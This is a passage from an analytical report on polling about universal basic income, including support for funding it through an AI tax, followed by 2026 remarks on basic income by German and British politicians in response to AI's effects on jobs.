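Polls give much higher figures than these votes, but the figures depend heavily on the wording. In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a federal payment of $1,000 a month to all adult citizens, whether or not they worked. In 2017 Ipsos asked people in Britain about a UBI that would cover basic needs, then repeated the question with different ways of paying for it. The European Social Survey of 2016 asked about a tax-funded payment to everyone that would replace many other benefits. In July 2026 the progressive pollster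 Data for Progress asked American voters about several uses for a tax on AI companies.

| Survey | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 45% |
| Ipsos, UK | UBI, with no mention of funding | 49% |
| Ipsos, UK | UBI with lower welfare spending | 37% |
| Ipsos, UK | UBI with higher taxes | 30% |
| Ipsos, UK | UBI with both | 22% |
| European Social Survey | Tax-funded UBI replacing many benefits | From 34% in Norway to 80% in Lithuania |
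| Data for Progress, US | AI tax to fund a UBI | 59% |
| Data for Progress, US | AI tax to fund expanded unemployment insurance | 70% |
| Data for Progress, US | AI tax to fund job creation | 74% |
| Data for Progress, US | AI tax to fund job training | 74% |

The British results are the clearest evidence on taxes, because the same people answered each version. Mentioning higher taxes cut support by 19 points. Mentioning both higher taxes and lower welfare spending cut it to 22 per cent, close to the share who voted yes in Switzerland and Oregon.

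A tax on AI companies does not seem to put people off in the same way, presumably because they expect someone else to pay it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2017 about a UBI for workers displaced by AI, 48 per cent were in favour. Fewer than half of those supporters were willing to pay higher taxes themselves, but 80 per cent wanted companies to. The 59 per cent in the Data for Progress poll may partly reflect the same preference. Taxes on AI revenue would cover only a tiny part of the cost, so a UBI large enough to live on would need the kind of taxes that cut support by 19 points in Britain.

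A UBI was still the least popular of the four uses for the money. The writer and UBI campaigner Scott Santens argued in response to the poll that a UBI was the only option that would also help people who kept their jobs but earned less. Voters could support more than one option, and if the same people answered every question, at least a third of them must have favoured both a UBI and job creation.

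In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes a Blue Rose Research survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, and to choose between a job guarantee and a UBI. They preferred the job guarantee. People who had voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris leaned towards a UBI, middle-aged people were more evenly split, and Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs. Fewer than 30 per cent of young people and non-voters thought it would be good to be free to pursue their interests instead of working, and these were the groups keenest on the idea.

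This is striking because respondents were asked to imagine a world in which almost no work needed doing. But none of them had lived in such a world, and most have only known one in which a job brings status. They were not hostile to sharing the gains, since more of them wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems than chose any other form of ownership.

Work requirements are popular in simpler questions too. In an advisory vote in April 2023, about 80 per cent of Wisconsin voters said that "able-bodied, childless adults" should have to look for work to receive "taxpayer-funded welfare benefits", though this wording encourages a yes vote. A fairer test would offer the same monthly payment to two randomly chosen halves of a sample, with a work requirement in one version only. The job guarantee questions do not isolate the effect of a work requirement, because a guaranteed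 job also offers company and a wage.

European opinion on a basic income varies more by country than by how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, support tended to be highest in countries with weaker welfare states, where people have less to lose if a UBI replaces existing benefits. In Switzerland, only about 35 per cent of people were in favour a few months after the referendum.

### Remarks and policy in Germany and Britain

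Two members of Germany's governing Christian Democrats (CDU) softened their tone on basic income in 2026 without changing the party's policy. One of them, digital minister Karsten Wildberger, said in March that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that by October he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to look closely at the concept. His concrete proposals were retraining and an AI tax.

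At the government's digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether AI would make a basic income necessary. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) notes that the party line would have been a plain no. Merz said he had always been reserved about the idea and saw its many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years. This was less a hint of sympathy, as the newspaper's headline calls it, than a refusal to rule the idea out, and Merz opposed even an AI tax later that month.

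The Social Democrats, who govern with the CDU, have focused on sharing the gains from AI. In September their members of parliament called for measures to distribute them fairly, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD-Fraktion* (2026). That aim is compatible with a UBI, but also with higher wages or shorter hours.

In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would need to cushion the decline of some industries with "some sort of UBI" and a system of lifelong learning. He named no amount and announced no trial, and the payment he had in mind would not be universal, because it was for workers in industries that AI threatens. Rogelberg's headline nevertheless presented his remark as a call for a basic income. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, had earlier described a UBI as an idea "whose time has come", but this was a personal endorsement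 that did not commit the government to anything.
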